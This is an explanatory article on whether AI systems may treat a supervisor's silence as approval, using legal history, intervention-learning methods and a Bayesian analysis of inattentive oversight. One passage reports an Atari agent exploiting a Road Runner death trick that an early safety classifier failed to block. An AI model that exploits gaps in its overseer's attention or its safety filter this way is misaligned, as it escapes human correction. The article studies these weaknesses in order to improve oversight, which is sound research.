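# Silence as consent: what an AI system can learn when its supervisor does not intervene

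## What does it mean to treat silence as consent?

Many AI systems learn from human supervisors, who watch what the system does and step in when something goes wrong. Developers train the system on those corrections, but corrections are usually scarce, and most behaviour draws no response. Developers often use the uncorrected behaviour too, by assuming the supervisor accepted it. Lawyers and philosophers argued about when silence implies consent centuries before anyone built that inference into software, and the conditions they set are a good guide to where it fails in machine learning.

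Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along a town's pavements while a supervisor at the depot watches through its cameras. The supervisor can stop the robot with a button or steer it with a joystick. One morning the robot saves twenty seconds by cutting across the corner of a front garden, and the supervisor does nothing. The log records the robot's position and action, with the correction field left empty. Overnight, the training software adds the shortcut to its examples of acceptable driving, and the following week the robot crosses more gardens.

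Treating silence as consent means reasoning that the supervisor would have corrected the shortcut if it had been unacceptable, and did not correct it, so it was acceptable. This argument is valid, but the log records only that no correction came. It does not establish that the supervisor would have corrected an unacceptable shortcut, since the supervisor may have been looking at another robot's camera feed.

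### Basic terms

Silence here means that the supervisor did not respond to a piece of behaviour by correcting it, objecting to it or taking over. A supervisor who chats with a colleague while a robot crosses a garden, without intervening, is silent in this sense. The supervisor is usually a person but can be a program. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor stops, overrides or corrects the system while it works.

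A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a mapping from observations to actions. For example, the robot's policy might include "if a bin blocks the pavement, go round it on the left". A reward is a number that scores what the system does, such as ten points for a parcel delivered and minus one for each minute of delay. A system that learns by trial and error adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The learned objective is what the trained system in effect pursues, whether it is stored as a reward function or shows only in the policy. The robot's owners wanted quick deliveries that keep off private ground. If enough silences have taught the robot that it may cross gardens, its learned objective is just quick deliveries, even though nobody wrote that objective down.

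In veto mode, or management by exception, the robot acts unless the supervisor objects. In consent mode, or management by consent, it stops at the edge of the garden and waits for approval. Designers can choose either mode, but silence lets the action go ahead only in veto mode. Even then, silence doesn't have to teach the robot to repeat the action, because a developer could discard every silence before training.

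### The maxim and its second half

The usual maxim for this inference is *qui tacet consentire videtur*, "who is silent seems to consent". Corral Talciani (2011) traces it to Rule 43 of the *Liber Sextus*, a collection of church law that the Bolognese jurist Dino da Mugello helped to write for Pope Boniface VIII between 1296 and 1298. Under Rule 44, by contrast, a silent person does not confess, but does not deny either. The Roman cases from which Dino generalised were narrow. A father who could have opposed a loan to his son, but kept quiet, counted as agreeing to it. So did a daughter who raised no objection to the betrothal her father had arranged. Roman jurists gave silence legal weight in cases like these because the silent person knew what was going on.

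*Con·éitet nád fúacair*, a note on an Old Irish proverb with the same meaning, quotes a longer form of the maxim that includes the restriction: *qui tacet consentire videtur, ubi loqui debuit ac potuit* (who is silent seems to consent, where he ought to have spoken and was able to). A passer-by who sees the robot in the garden and walks on has no duty to speak, so we can infer nothing from their silence. The depot supervisor does have that duty, so what we can infer depends almost entirely on whether the supervisor was able to speak, which means having seen the shortcut, understood it and been able to reach the button in time.

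The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, relied on the long form in *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962). In 1908 French authorities sent the government of Siam, now Thailand, fifty sets of border maps, and one map put the temple on the Cambodian side. Siam's interior minister thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies, and nobody in the government objected to the map. A 1904 treaty had set the frontier along the watershed, and Thailand believed its own survey of 1934–35 showed that the mapped line departed from it. Yet Thai governments did not raise the temple in treaty talks in 1937 or before a conciliation commission in 1947. The judges held that the circumstances had called for a reaction within a reasonable period, and that Thailand had accepted the map by not reacting.

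Two points in the judgment make sense for a court but don't help with training an AI system. Thailand argued that only minor officials had seen the maps. The judges disbelieved this, and added that a government which shows maps only to minor officials does so at its own risk. They also held that Thailand had accepted the line in 1937 even if it believed the line to be wrong. A court has to decide who bears the consequences of a silence, whereas training requires evidence of what the supervisor wants. A ruling that the depot supervisor should have been watching may settle who pays for the flowerbed, but it doesn't correct the robot's training data.

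### When silence counts: Simmons's conditions

The philosopher A. John Simmons worked out in more detail what "ought" and "able" require. He did so in *Tacit consent and political obligation* (1976), an article on whether citizens have silently agreed to obey their governments, and revised the account in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). His example is a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented, Simmons argues, as fully as if they had shouted "aye", provided that five conditions hold:

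1. It is clear that consent is in question, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not cost the person dearly.

A board member who is silent because he is asleep has not consented. Neither has one who could object only by performing a perfect back handspring, or one whose chairman is also the local magistrate and jails objectors. But a member who keeps quiet to avoid ordinary awkwardness, such as losing a lift to the station, has still consented. Simmons concedes that the condition about the consequences of objecting is open to dispute, since one could equally say that a frightened person gives real consent that is not binding.

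Simmons used the list to argue against John Locke, who had held that merely travelling on a country's highways amounts to consent to its government, whatever the traveller intends. For Simmons, consent has to be deliberate and knowing. A supervisor may do the job well, watching every second of the delivery robot's drive, and still fail the first condition. If they think of the button as an emergency brake, they don't know that leaving it alone counts as endorsing the route.

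The trial of Thomas More in 1535 shows that silence can mislead when speaking is dangerous. Thomas Cromwell had asked More whether he accepted Henry VIII as head of the English church, and More declined to answer. At the trial, the king's attorney called this silence proof of a malicious mind. More replied with the short form of the maxim, saying that if his silence meant anything, it confirmed the statute. Corral Talciani rules out a literal reading of this reply, because More did not approve of the statute and knew that an honest answer could lead to his execution. The king's attorney was therefore closer to More's actual view of the statute than the maxim was. The prosecutors did not press the charge of malicious silence, and More was convicted on other testimony and executed.

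### The default in law

Modern contract law mostly presumes the opposite of the maxim. Article 18 of the United Nations convention on international sales states that "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance", and UNCITRAL (2004), the UN commission on trade law, has collected decisions that follow this rule. An English court ruled similarly in 1862, after an uncle wrote to his nephew that he would consider the nephew's horse his own if he heard no more about it. The judges held that nobody can impose on another person a duty to reject an offer.

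The exceptions mostly depend on how the parties have dealt with each other. In 1992, a federal court in New York found that two firms' past dealings had created a duty to object promptly, so a late objection counted as acceptance. California courts can also treat silence as acceptance when the parties have an existing relationship or previous dealings, according to the authorities in Justia's *CACI No. 310. Contract Formation*, a model jury instruction. Silence can also bind someone who takes a benefit. *Exceptions* (2016), a textbook chapter on the American Restatement of Contracts, gives the example of a carpenter who comes across a collapsing porch and repairs it. The owner has to pay if they could have refused the repair and had reason to expect a bill.

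European data-protection law is stricter. Recital 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in *GDPR Recitals*, says that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity are not consent. The European Data Protection Board's guide *Consent under GDPR* (2026) applies this rule to websites, which cannot treat scrolling as agreement and have to ask for an unmistakable act, such as ticking a box. Consent is also invalid if refusing it brings negative consequences, and the organisation that wants the data has to demonstrate that the consent was valid. A developer who trains an AI system on uncorrected behaviour does the reverse, treating silence as approval until something shows otherwise, and doesn't have to demonstrate that the supervisor was looking.

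### How a supervisor's silence fails the conditions

Inattention is the plainest violation of the awareness condition. A supervisor who is on the phone is in the same position as the sleeping board member. Selective monitoring, which means watching only some of the behaviour, violates the condition for whole classes of action. If the supervisor opens the camera feed only at road crossings, they never see a garden, and the log records thousands of silences about gardens that reflect no judgement. Too little time violates the conditions about the period for objecting. The robot may clear the corner of the garden in four seconds when the supervisor needs five to notice, decide and press.

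Automation complacency, the habit of checking a system less because it has usually been right, is harder to classify. A complacent supervisor is awake, knows the procedure and has the button within reach, so the silence appears to meet Simmons's conditions almost perfectly. But Simmons drew up the list to decide when silence binds people, and silence can still bind them long after it has stopped being informative. If a board has approved its chairman's proposals without objection for ten years, its silence still counts as consent to the next one, but is weak evidence of what the members think of it.

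The condition about the downsides of intervening doesn't match any of these failures. If a depot manager counts every stop against the supervisor's record, the supervisor will intervene less often, even if they see everything and have plenty of time.

### Three things a silence can mean

The empty field in the robot's log could mean at least three things. The supervisor may have wanted the robot to take the garden route. The supervisor may have preferred the pavement but tolerated the route, because one corner of grass did not seem worth a stop. Or the supervisor may not have seen what the robot did, and so formed no view. Each case calls for different training. The robot should take the route more often if the supervisor wants it, keep it as a permissible fallback if the supervisor tolerates it, and learn nothing about the supervisor's wishes if nobody saw it. Software that records all three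 cases as "acceptable" is already making a mistake, and if it then imitates everything it recorded, it treats what the supervisor only tolerated as something the supervisor wanted.

A silence can meet all of Simmons's conditions without showing that the person wants what is happening. Simmons separates consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval. A board member who keeps quiet only from embarrassment at being the lone dissenter has consented in the first sense without approving of anything (*A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*). Work on reward learning supports a similar conclusion. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan point out that a person who switches a robot off has also decided against steering it or talking to it, and that this decision carries information about what the person wants. The argument extends naturally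 to doing nothing, as long as the person was choosing. A supervisor who watches the shortcut and chooses not to press the button has judged it no worse than the bother of interrupting it, but may still not have liked it.

Some trainers use silence to mean disapproval. Loftin and colleagues had people teach simple behaviours to a virtual agent by rewarding or punishing its actions, and sorted the sessions by when the trainer responded. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, so silence suggested a mistake. In only 6 did the trainer punish errors and ignore correct actions, which would justify reading silence as approval. In most of the others, the trainer responded to both. The depot supervisor has only a stop button, so unlike these trainers, they cannot reward correct actions. The result is still evidence against the idea that "no news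 is good news" is how people naturally teach.

An obvious remedy is to tell people what their silence will mean. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). Their 26 volunteers watched videos of the game Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, staying silent about 30% of the time on average. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Critiques from the volunteers who were told that silence meant approval helped a learning agent the least. On one of the two game boards, the agent averaged 371 points with their critiques, 410 with those from the other group, 413 with those from the first, open-ended round, and 354 with no teacher. On the other board, the averages were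 447, 459, 462 and 426. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the groups, since both did the open-ended round first.

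## Which training methods count uncorrected behaviour as approved?

Most methods that train a robot on its supervisor's interventions also use the stretches in which the supervisor did nothing. Some train the robot to imitate those stretches. Others label them as good enough, or only score them higher than behaviour that led to an intervention. A few discard them. The choice matters because these stretches usually make up most of the recorded data.

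All of these methods divide behaviour into steps. Each step consists of a situation, such as a camera image and a speed, and the action the robot took in it.

### HG-DAgger: no label

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is behavioural cloning, in which the robot learns to copy what a person does in each situation. Small copying errors lead the robot into situations the person never encountered, where it has no example to copy and makes larger errors. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses this by letting the robot act and asking an expert what it should have done at every step. The expert is never silent, but answering at every step is a lot of work. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a thirty-second task at twenty steps a second needs 600 answers.

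*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the supervisor decide when to step in (HG stands for "human-gated"). The car drives itself until the supervisor judges that it has left the "permitted set" of safe situations. The supervisor then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The software records training examples only while the supervisor is driving, so uncorrected steps get no label. The researchers used this method to teach a car to weave between parked vehicles. In simulation, the car learned to avoid collisions faster and more steadily than with DAgger or behavioural cloning.

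HG-DAgger discards what the robot does while the supervisor is silent. If the delivery robot already cuts across gardens and nobody stops it, the method adds no example for or against the shortcut, and the retrained robot may well keep taking it. The method also needs an alert supervisor. Kelly and colleagues warn in a footnote that it doesn't suit tasks where the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

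### Expert Intervention Learning: "good enough"

In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed using the steps that HG-DAgger throws away. They called the method Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, give the fuller account, which starts from three assumptions about the supervisor:

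1. The supervisor regards some set of situation-action pairs, called G, as good enough.
2. While the robot stays inside G, the supervisor does not intervene, even if they would have acted differently.
3. As soon as the robot leaves G, the supervisor takes over and brings it back.

The robot's log doesn't show whether the supervisor would have corrected anything unacceptable, so the third assumption is that they would have. With this assumption, the software can label every recorded step. It labels the robot's steps as good enough, except for the last ones before each intervention, which it labels as bad. How many steps it should label as bad depends partly on the supervisor's reaction time. It labels everything the supervisor did while in control as intervention steps, to be copied.

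The robot learns a cost function Q(s, a), which gives a number to taking action a in situation s, and its policy is to pick the action with the lowest cost. Each category of step puts a constraint on Q, where B is a fixed threshold between good enough and bad:

- Good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B
- Bad: Q(s, a) > B
- Intervention: Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′

Training replaces these constraints with hinge losses, penalties that are zero when a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation. For a good-enough step the penalty is max(0, Q(s, a) − B), and for a bad step it is max(0, B − Q(s, a)). For an intervention step it is the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all other actions a′. The total loss is the sum of the first two penalties plus λ times the third, so λ sets the weight on copying the supervisor. Dropping the good-enough and bad penalties gives HG-DAgger.

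Suppose the threshold B is 0, the value Spencer and colleagues used. If the robot's current cost for an uncorrected garden crossing is 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 and training lowers the cost until it reaches 0. EIL therefore treats silence as a sign that the crossing is no worse than the threshold, which is closer to toleration than to endorsement. But the robot always picks the action with the lowest cost, so lowering the cost of the crossing can still make it more likely.

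Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn from scratch while a person supervised. The step counts in the table show how much data each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions. Jerkiness, measured after 24 rounds of training, is how abruptly the steering changed.

| Method | Supervisor's steps | All steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles (m) |
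|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 (never succeeded) | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner and with less help, but the car wove from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger having learned mostly from jerky emergency recoveries, whereas EIL had also learned from the smooth driving that nobody interrupted. This is decent evidence that a supervisor's silence can carry useful information, though it comes from one small car on one corner.

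In the conference's published reviews of the 2020 paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, one reviewer thought the comparison might be unfair because HG-DAgger had trained on half as many steps. The 2021 account partly addresses this by measuring jerkiness after the same number of rounds for both methods. The reviewer's other objections are harder to answer: that learning from a supervisor's inaction was not a new idea, that people cannot pay constant attention, and that a real supervisor would probably not take over the moment the robot left G.

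Spencer and colleagues tested an unreliable supervisor in a simulated racing game by replacing the person with a neural network that both drove and decided when to intervene. The network often gave very different scores to similar situations, so some bad steps were labelled good and some good steps bad. EIL learned quickly at first and then plateaued, which the researchers take as a sign of how a novice supervisor might affect the system. However, HG-DAgger also plateaued, and it does not use silence as a signal, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mislabelled silences from that of inconsistent driving.

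In a separate simulation, the supervisor's strictness varied. A very strict supervisor wasted effort correcting driving that was already fine, while a very lax one hardly ever intervened and the car failed to learn.

### RLIF: a reward of zero

EIL still trains the robot to copy what the supervisor does after taking over. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that the supervisor's actions can be a poor example to copy. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has shown that something went wrong, but the car should learn to avoid such situations rather than to slam on its brakes.

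RLIF learns from the timing of interventions using reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The software keeps all the steps. Since no reward is above zero, a policy that nobody ever interrupts gets the best possible score.

An uncorrected step can still lose value because of what follows it. Reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier steps, usually shrinking them a little each time. If 99% is passed back at each step, an action taken 50 steps before an intervention receives about 60% of the penalty. The delivery robot could learn to avoid a garden path that reliably leads to trouble, even though the supervisor reacted only to the trouble. But if the robot crosses the garden and continues down the street without incident, the crossing keeps its perfect score.

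Luo and colleagues assume that the supervisor is more likely to intervene when the robot acts badly, but not that the supervisor is a skilled driver. In their simulations, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best variant of DAgger, with a larger advantage when the simulated expert was a poor one. The results also depended on the rule the expert used to decide when to intervene.

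### Saunders and colleagues: "not blocked"

An earlier project used silence to train a replacement for the supervisor. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an AI agent learn to play Atari games and block any action that was about to cause a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. For every step, the software stored the situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. After about four and a half hours, the researchers used these records to train a classifier called the Blocker, which took over the person's job. Uncorrected steps were labelled "not blocked", so the Blocker learned to let similar steps through.

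The overseer tolerated bad play and blocked only catastrophes, so silence meant only that a move was not catastrophic. The agent learned which moves were good from the game's own score. The conditions for oversight were also close to ideal, since two of the researchers did it themselves and watched every frame of a game slowed down to suit them.

The labels still contained mistakes. In *Road Runner*, dying at the right moment lets a player repeat the first level and score more points. The agent eventually found a way to do this in the top right corner of the screen, and an early version of the Blocker let it through. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. With the retrained Blocker, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A wrong label could be either a needless block or a catastrophe that the overseer had missed, so the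 result doesn't measure the effect of false silences alone. But it shows that a few bad labels can do a lot of harm when the agent learns by trial and error, because an agent that stumbles on a wrongly permitted way to score will repeat it.

### IWR and Sirius: imitate, but with less weight

Some methods go further than EIL and have the robot copy its own uncorrected steps. In Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), Mandlekar and colleagues put the supervisor's steps in one dataset and the robot's in another, then train the robot on equal amounts from each. If a log has 900 robot steps and 100 supervisor steps, each supervisor step counts nine times as much as each robot step, but the robot learns to imitate both.

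Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a rod and thread it through a ring. IWR succeeded 87.3% of the time, against 75.3% for HG-DAgger. When they mixed all the steps together without rebalancing, the figure was 74.7%, so the uncorrected steps helped only when they did not outweigh the corrections. Differences in the data do not seem to explain the gap between IWR and HG-DAgger. Each method's robot made its own mistakes, but IWR again reached 87.3% when it was applied to the recordings collected for HG-DAgger. On a coffee-making task with three operators, using IWR instead of HG-DAgger on the HG-DAgger recordings raised success from 69.6% to 85.6%.

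These are the best results in favour of keeping uncorrected steps, but they don't depend on anybody having approved of those steps. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that a robot trained only on corrections can change its behaviour a great deal and start making mistakes in new places. Training it to copy its own earlier steps as well keeps it close to what it did before, so it tends to get stuck where the supervisor has already shown it a way out. This would work just as well if the supervisor had no opinion about the uncorrected steps. It would also preserve any bad habit the supervisor had missed.

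*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) refined the weighting in a system called Sirius, which sorts steps into human demonstrations, interventions, robot steps just before an intervention, and all other robot steps. If these make up 10%, 10%, 5% and 75% of a log, Sirius trains as though the shares were 10%, 50%, 0% and 40%. Each intervention step then counts five times, each ordinary robot step counts about half as much as it otherwise would, and the steps just before an intervention have no weight. Liu and colleagues justify keeping the ordinary robot steps by observing that a robot working alone "usually performs reasonable behaviors".

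Their experiments suggest that training benefits from some uncorrected behaviour but doesn't need all of it. Performance was worse when the supervisor's data entirely replaced the robot's own steps. But the researchers could discard most of the log if they removed the runs with the fewest interventions first. In one simulated task, keeping about 15% of the data worked at least as well as keeping all of it. A single operator supervised each task and had to watch constantly, so the operator's silence was more likely than usual to reflect a judgment about the robot's behaviour.

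### SPARC: acceptable unless cancelled

In the methods so far, the supervisor sees an action as it happens or just before. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) describes SPARC, a system that gave the supervisor explicit notice. SPARC helped a small humanoid robot tutor children playing a game about food chains. The robot showed each proposed action, such as congratulating the child, on a teacher's tablet. The teacher could accept the action, cancel it or choose another. If the teacher did nothing, the robot went ahead after a short delay, and the system assumed the action was acceptable. Accepted actions earned a reward of +1 and refused ones −1.

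This is veto mode with a notice period, and it seems to fit Simmons's conditions for tacit consent well. The teacher knew what the robot was about to do and had a set time to object with a tap. But she had no information about the learning algorithm, so although she knew that her silence would let an action happen, she didn't know how it would shape later ones.

One teacher supervised the robot as it worked with 25 children, and her diary shows how hard her responses were to interpret. Early on, she cancelled suggestions in bulk to avoid inappropriate ones, and wrote that she was dismissing more than she wanted to. Later she let many through, but noticed that she had been automatically skipping good ones. The robot made suggestions so often that she sometimes had no time to judge them properly. It learned to time its actions much as she had, and it encouraged the children to explore more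 of the game than a passive robot did. But the number of suggestions she accepted did not rise over the sessions, so the data did not show the hoped-for reduction in work.

*From Evaluating to Teaching*, a companion paper by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, reports that the teacher made a few errors and had a button for deleting the resulting examples. The button helps only with mistakes the teacher notices, so it can't help with an action she never looked at.

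### What current robot models do

Developers now train vision-language-action models (VLAs) to control many robots. A VLA is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. People still supervise the robots and intervene, but the newer training methods mostly judge uncorrected steps with a value function, a learned estimate of how well the task is likely to go from a given point.

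*π∗0.6* (2025) doesn't count silence by itself as approval. During training, each action is marked as good to follow or not. Human corrections always get a positive mark, on the assumption that the experts correct well, while the value function determines the marks for the robot's own actions. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), the robot plans a short sequence of actions. If the operator corrects three steps in the middle, the software overwrites those three and keeps the rest as planned. Reinforcement learning then estimates the value of the whole sequence.

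Some recent methods also do not treat every human correction as reliable. *ROVE* (2026) addresses the problem that people controlling a humanoid robot are often hesitant or wrong. It uses a value function to choose which actions to learn from, whoever performed them. *BEE* (2026) keeps the robot close to the human's corrections only where those corrections are consistent.

Using a value function removes the explicit assumption that silence means approval, but it doesn't necessarily remove the problem. If the delivery robot's value function has learned from successful deliveries, it will rate the garden shortcut highly because the parcel arrives sooner. Only a correction, or a reward that takes account of gardens, would lower that rating, so the robot learns the shortcut if the supervisor misses it.

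Other recent systems leave most of the robot's behaviour unchanged. *OopsieRecover* (2026) turns a few corrections and a spoken or written explanation into a rule that steers the robot in similar situations, without retraining the underlying model. Uncorrected behaviour gets no label but stays the same. *UniIntervene++* (2026) has a second learned program decide when to intervene, with a person as a backstop. Most of the silences then come from that program, so they are only as informative as its judgement is reliable.

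Researchers can also treat silence as approval when they measure progress by how often people intervene. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, and presents this as reduced reliance on people. That is a natural interpretation if the operators were equally attentive throughout, but the rate could also fall because they grew complacent.

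### The case for counting silence

Uncorrected steps are practical to use because collecting them takes almost no extra work. Somebody has to watch the robot anyway to keep it safe, and every minute of watching yields hundreds of steps that HG-DAgger would discard. Spencer and colleagues trained a car to avoid collisions with about a minute of human driving. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a robot can learn to stay within the good-enough region from only a record of when somebody pressed an emergency stop. This would suit the depot supervisor, who may find it much easier to press a button than to steer a robot well with a joystick.

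Silence is an easy way to approve behaviour only if watching takes no effort. Saunders and colleagues calculated how long their overseer had to watch an agent playing the game *Pong*. The overseer needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took around four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. As a system improves, its supervisor has to watch for longer to make each correction and is more tempted to look away.

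## How much evidence of approval does a silence carry?

Training methods differ in how much weight they give a silence. HG-DAgger gives it none, while EIL treats it as proof that a step was good enough. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence, the weight should depend mostly on how likely the supervisor was to be watching.

### A single silence

The depot supervisor watches a given action with probability w, the watching probability. When watching, they correct an unacceptable action in time with probability d, the correction probability, and correct an acceptable one with probability f, the false-alarm probability. A supervisor who isn't watching corrects nothing.

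An unacceptable garden crossing therefore draws a correction with probability wd and passes in silence with probability 1 − wd. An acceptable crossing passes in silence with probability 1 − wf. Dividing the second silence by the first gives the likelihood ratio:

L = (1 − wf) / (1 − wd)

L is the probability of silence after acceptable behaviour divided by the probability of silence after unacceptable behaviour. When the supervisor is silent, we multiply the odds that the behaviour was acceptable by L. If L is 1, the odds stay the same, so the silence carries no information.

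Suppose one garden crossing in ten is unacceptable (some residents don't mind), so the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of "acceptable". Suppose also that d is 0.9 and f is 0.02. If the supervisor always watches, L is 0.98/0.10 = 9.8. The odds rise to about 88 to 1, and the chance that the crossing was unacceptable falls from 10% to 1.1%. The table shows the results when the supervisor is less attentive.

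| Watching probability (w) | Likelihood ratio (L) | Chance the crossing was unacceptable, after a silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 7.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% |

These values are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure w and d for their own supervisors, but the pattern is general. Looking away for a tenth of the time nearly halves the ratio, because the share of unacceptable crossings that get no intervention rises from 10% to 19%. EIL's assumption that the supervisor always takes over amounts to setting both w and d to 1, which makes the denominator zero and silence proof of approval.

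Unlike a silence, a correction is equally strong evidence however attentive the supervisor is. Its likelihood ratio is wd/wf, and the w cancels, leaving d/f, or 45 in this example. One correction therefore raises the chance that the crossing was unacceptable from 10% to 83%. A distracted supervisor makes fewer corrections, and their silences are much weaker evidence than an attentive supervisor's. When nobody knows w, this favours HG-DAgger's approach of learning only from corrections.

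Labels that rely on silence can look accurate even when nobody is watching. If nine in ten crossings are acceptable, software that marks every crossing as acceptable is right 90% of the time. A developer who finds that 90% of the labels are correct therefore has no evidence that the supervisor was watching.

### Repeated silences

Many weak silences can add up to stronger evidence if each action has its own independent chance of being watched. If the robot crosses the same garden five times, nobody objects, and w is 0.3, the five ratios multiply to about 4.7. The chance that crossing this garden is unacceptable then falls to 2.3%.

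Attention doesn't usually work like that. A supervisor who is on the phone during the first crossing may well still be on the phone during the second. Take the extreme case, in which the supervisor either watches the whole session, with probability 0.3, or misses all of it. The probabilities of five silences are then:

- If the crossing is acceptable: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.971
- If it is unacceptable: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.700

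The ratio is about 1.4, almost the same as for one silence, and the chance that the crossing is unacceptable is still 7.4%. More silences from the same session can't help much, because an absent supervisor stays silent whatever the robot does, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − w), which is 1.43 here.

If supervisors sometimes make needless corrections, a very long silence is weaker evidence of approval than a short one. After a hundred uncorrected crossings in one session, the ratio is down to 1.06. A watching supervisor would probably have made at least one needless correction by then, so the silence suggests that nobody was watching.

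Silences from different days combine into stronger evidence of approval if the supervisor's attention on one day doesn't predict their attention on the next, and if their errors of judgement are also independent. The second condition is doubtful. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a teacher who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. A supervisor who mistakes a private lawn for a public verge will let the robot cross it every day.

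### What real interventions show

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined when people intervene. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 steps of data. The researchers scored each step with a separately trained value function. By this measure, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not the person intervened. The difference was that the robot's progress had stalled or reversed in the steps before an intervention.

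The researchers then tested how well two simple rules predicted interventions in held-out data, where people intervened at about 8.4% of steps. The first rule flagged steps where the robot's action was poor. People had intervened at 11.4% of the flagged steps, and the rule caught 45% of all interventions. The second rule, which flagged stalled progress, did better. People had intervened at 17.5% of the steps it flagged, and it caught 61% of all interventions.

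These figures imply that silence is only about 1.05 times as likely after a good action as after a poor one, and about 1.16 times as likely during progress as during stalling. Silence would therefore lower a 10% suspicion of a poor action to 9.6%, and a 10% suspicion of stalling to 8.8%.

These ratios may not reflect how much evidence silence provides in general. The value function counts an action as poor if a well-trained robot would have done better, and a supervisor may reasonably let many such actions pass. Each attempt at a task also took about 100 steps, so a person who reacted to a bad stretch would already have left several bad steps uncorrected. It makes more sense to treat silence as evidence about a whole stretch of behaviour than about a single step. Even then, the developer can't multiply the ratios for neighbouring silences, because those silences share a cause.

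The link with progress may partly reflect the task, since the participants' job was to step in when the robot was failing or progressing too slowly. But many supervisors have a similar job. This is a problem in the garden example, because the shortcut gets the parcel delivered sooner and a supervisor who reacts to stalled progress has no reason to examine it.

### Doing nothing as a choice

The correction probability d treats the supervisor's decision as a single number. Other researchers have modelled the decision itself. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan assume that a person picks from a set of options, and that the probability of picking an option grows exponentially with its reward. With an off switch, the options are to press it or to do nothing. Doing nothing lets the robot finish its planned route, while pressing the switch leaves it standing where it is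 for the rest of the time. The probability of doing nothing is then:

P(do nothing) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_continue − R_stop)))

R_continue and R_stop are the rewards of the two outcomes, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose β is 2, and a supervisor who doesn't mind the garden crossing values continuing 1 point more than stopping, while one who does mind values it 1 point less. The first stays silent 88% of the time and the second 12%, so the likelihood ratio is 7.4. If β is 0, both choose at random and silence carries no information.

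This model spells out the supervisor's choice between letting the robot cross the lawn and leaving it stranded in the middle. A supervisor who dislikes the shortcut may still prefer the robot to finish. If so, supervisors who like the shortcut and those who dislike it both usually stay silent, and the ratio is close to 1.

However, the model assumes the supervisor is making a choice. Lowering β doesn't represent inattention, because a person with β = 0 presses the switch half the time, whereas an absent supervisor never does. A simple fix is to set the probability of silence to (1 − w) + w × P(do nothing), where w is the probability that the supervisor is paying attention. With w at 0.3, the ratio drops from 7.4 to 1.3.

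Jeon, Milli and Dragan simulated a robot learning from a person who could either switch it off or correct its path. When the person chose the better type of feedback, the robot learned more by also considering the type they hadn't used. But when the person chose at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate ended up with badly wrong beliefs about the reward. The researchers conclude that if people seem poor at choosing between types of feedback, it is safer to drop the assumption.

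In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) train robots with a model of when people intervene. They argue that if a person chose not to intervene, the robot's actions were already good enough. In their model, the person intervenes with probability Φ(G − c), where G is how much better the person's own action would be than the one they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability rises from 0 to 1 as G increases and is 0.5 when G equals c.

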